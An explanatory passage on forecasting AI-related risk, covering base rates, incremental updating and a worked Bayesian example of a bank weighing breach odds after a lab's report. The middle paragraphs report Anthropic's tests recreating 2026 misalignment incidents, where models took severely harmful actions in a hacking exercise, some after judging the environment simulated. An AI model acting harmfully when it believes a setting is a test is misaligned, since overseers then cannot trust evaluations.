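*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) follows the training through all four years. The training took less than an hour, and the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of the untrained, a modest gain for so little time. The experiment tested the whole course, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lesson on base rates.

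Forecasters also have to know when to move away from the base rate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 predictions from forecasting tournaments. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or repeated their first answer. This is a correlation, and small changes are not always right. A security chief who learns that attackers have defeated the company's own login product should revise their estimate sharply at once.

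AI incidents may be harder to forecast than elections, because the reference classes are new and the systems keep changing. Anthropic's pre-release tests are in effect forecasts of how a model will behave, and the company admits they did not predict misalignment as severe as it found in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

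Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the company is cautious about what those results predict, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

For abilities that improve steadily, a trend can serve as the base rate. A forecaster who had extended Epoch AI's trend line from early 2025 would have expected exploit-writing like Mythos's to arrive about seven months later than it did. That would have been a real mistake, but a smaller one than assuming AI would stop improving.

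### A worked example for one bank

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how a bank could combine a base rate with a lab's report. The bank first writes a question that will have a clear answer: will it suffer a breach in the next twelve months that it must report to its supervisor? It takes a base rate of 5% from past breaches at similar banks.

Next, the bank considers that AI may already have made the old rate too low. It weights three cases, in which AI multiplies the chance of a breach by 1, 1.5 or 3. The weighted average is 7.4%.

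A lab then publishes a report that attackers are using its model against banks. The forecaster estimates that the likelihoods of such a report in the three cases are in the ratio 1:2:4. To get the new weights, the forecaster multiplies each old weight by its number in the ratio and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| AI's effect on the chance of a breach | Chance of a breach | Weight before | Relative likelihood of the report | Weight after |
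|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 5% | 50% | 1 | 28% |
| × 1.5 | 7.5% | 35% | 2 | 39% |
| × 3 | 15% | 15% | 4 | 33% |
| Weighted average | | 7.4% | | 9.3% |

The ratio is the hardest number to choose, and it should reflect the quality of the report. A ratio of 1:2:4 might suit a report that a victim has confirmed and that includes details banks can check in their own logs. If the report looks more like marketing, the forecaster might use 1:1.2:1.5, which would raise the estimate only to 7.9%. Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper repeats the lab's report and the forecaster applies 1:2:4 again, the estimate rises to 11.4%, although the bank has learned nothing new.

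The bank can then use the estimate to decide whether to buy a security control. Suppose the control costs $400,000 a year and would halve the chance of a breach that would cost $10 million. It is worth buying if the annual chance of a breach is above 8%, so the bank would have declined it at 7.4% but should buy it at 9.3%.

The bank should set a review date when it makes the decision. Anthropic revised its July account within six weeks, so a first review after two months would catch a correction of that kind. A second review after a year can use new data, but the bank will need more than its own experience. A year without a breach was likely in all three cases, so it lowers the estimate only from 9.3% to 9.1%.

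Other banks' experience is more informative. Suppose 50 similar banks share their records, and 3 of the banks had a breach that year. If breaches are independent, that count lowers the estimate from 9.3% to 7.0%. The control is then no longer worth $400,000, and the bank can drop it based on evidence rather than because news coverage has faded.

The bank should record the question, the base rate and its source, the weights, the ratio it chose for the lab's report and the reasons for that ratio, so that its forecast can be scored. If 9 of 100 such banks had a breach, a forecast of 9.3% for each would average a Brier score of 0.082, and a forecast of 5% would average 0.084. The bank needs many forecasts to detect so small a difference, so it should also record predictions that it can check sooner, such as whether the lab will correct its report within three months or whether a victim will confirm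 it.
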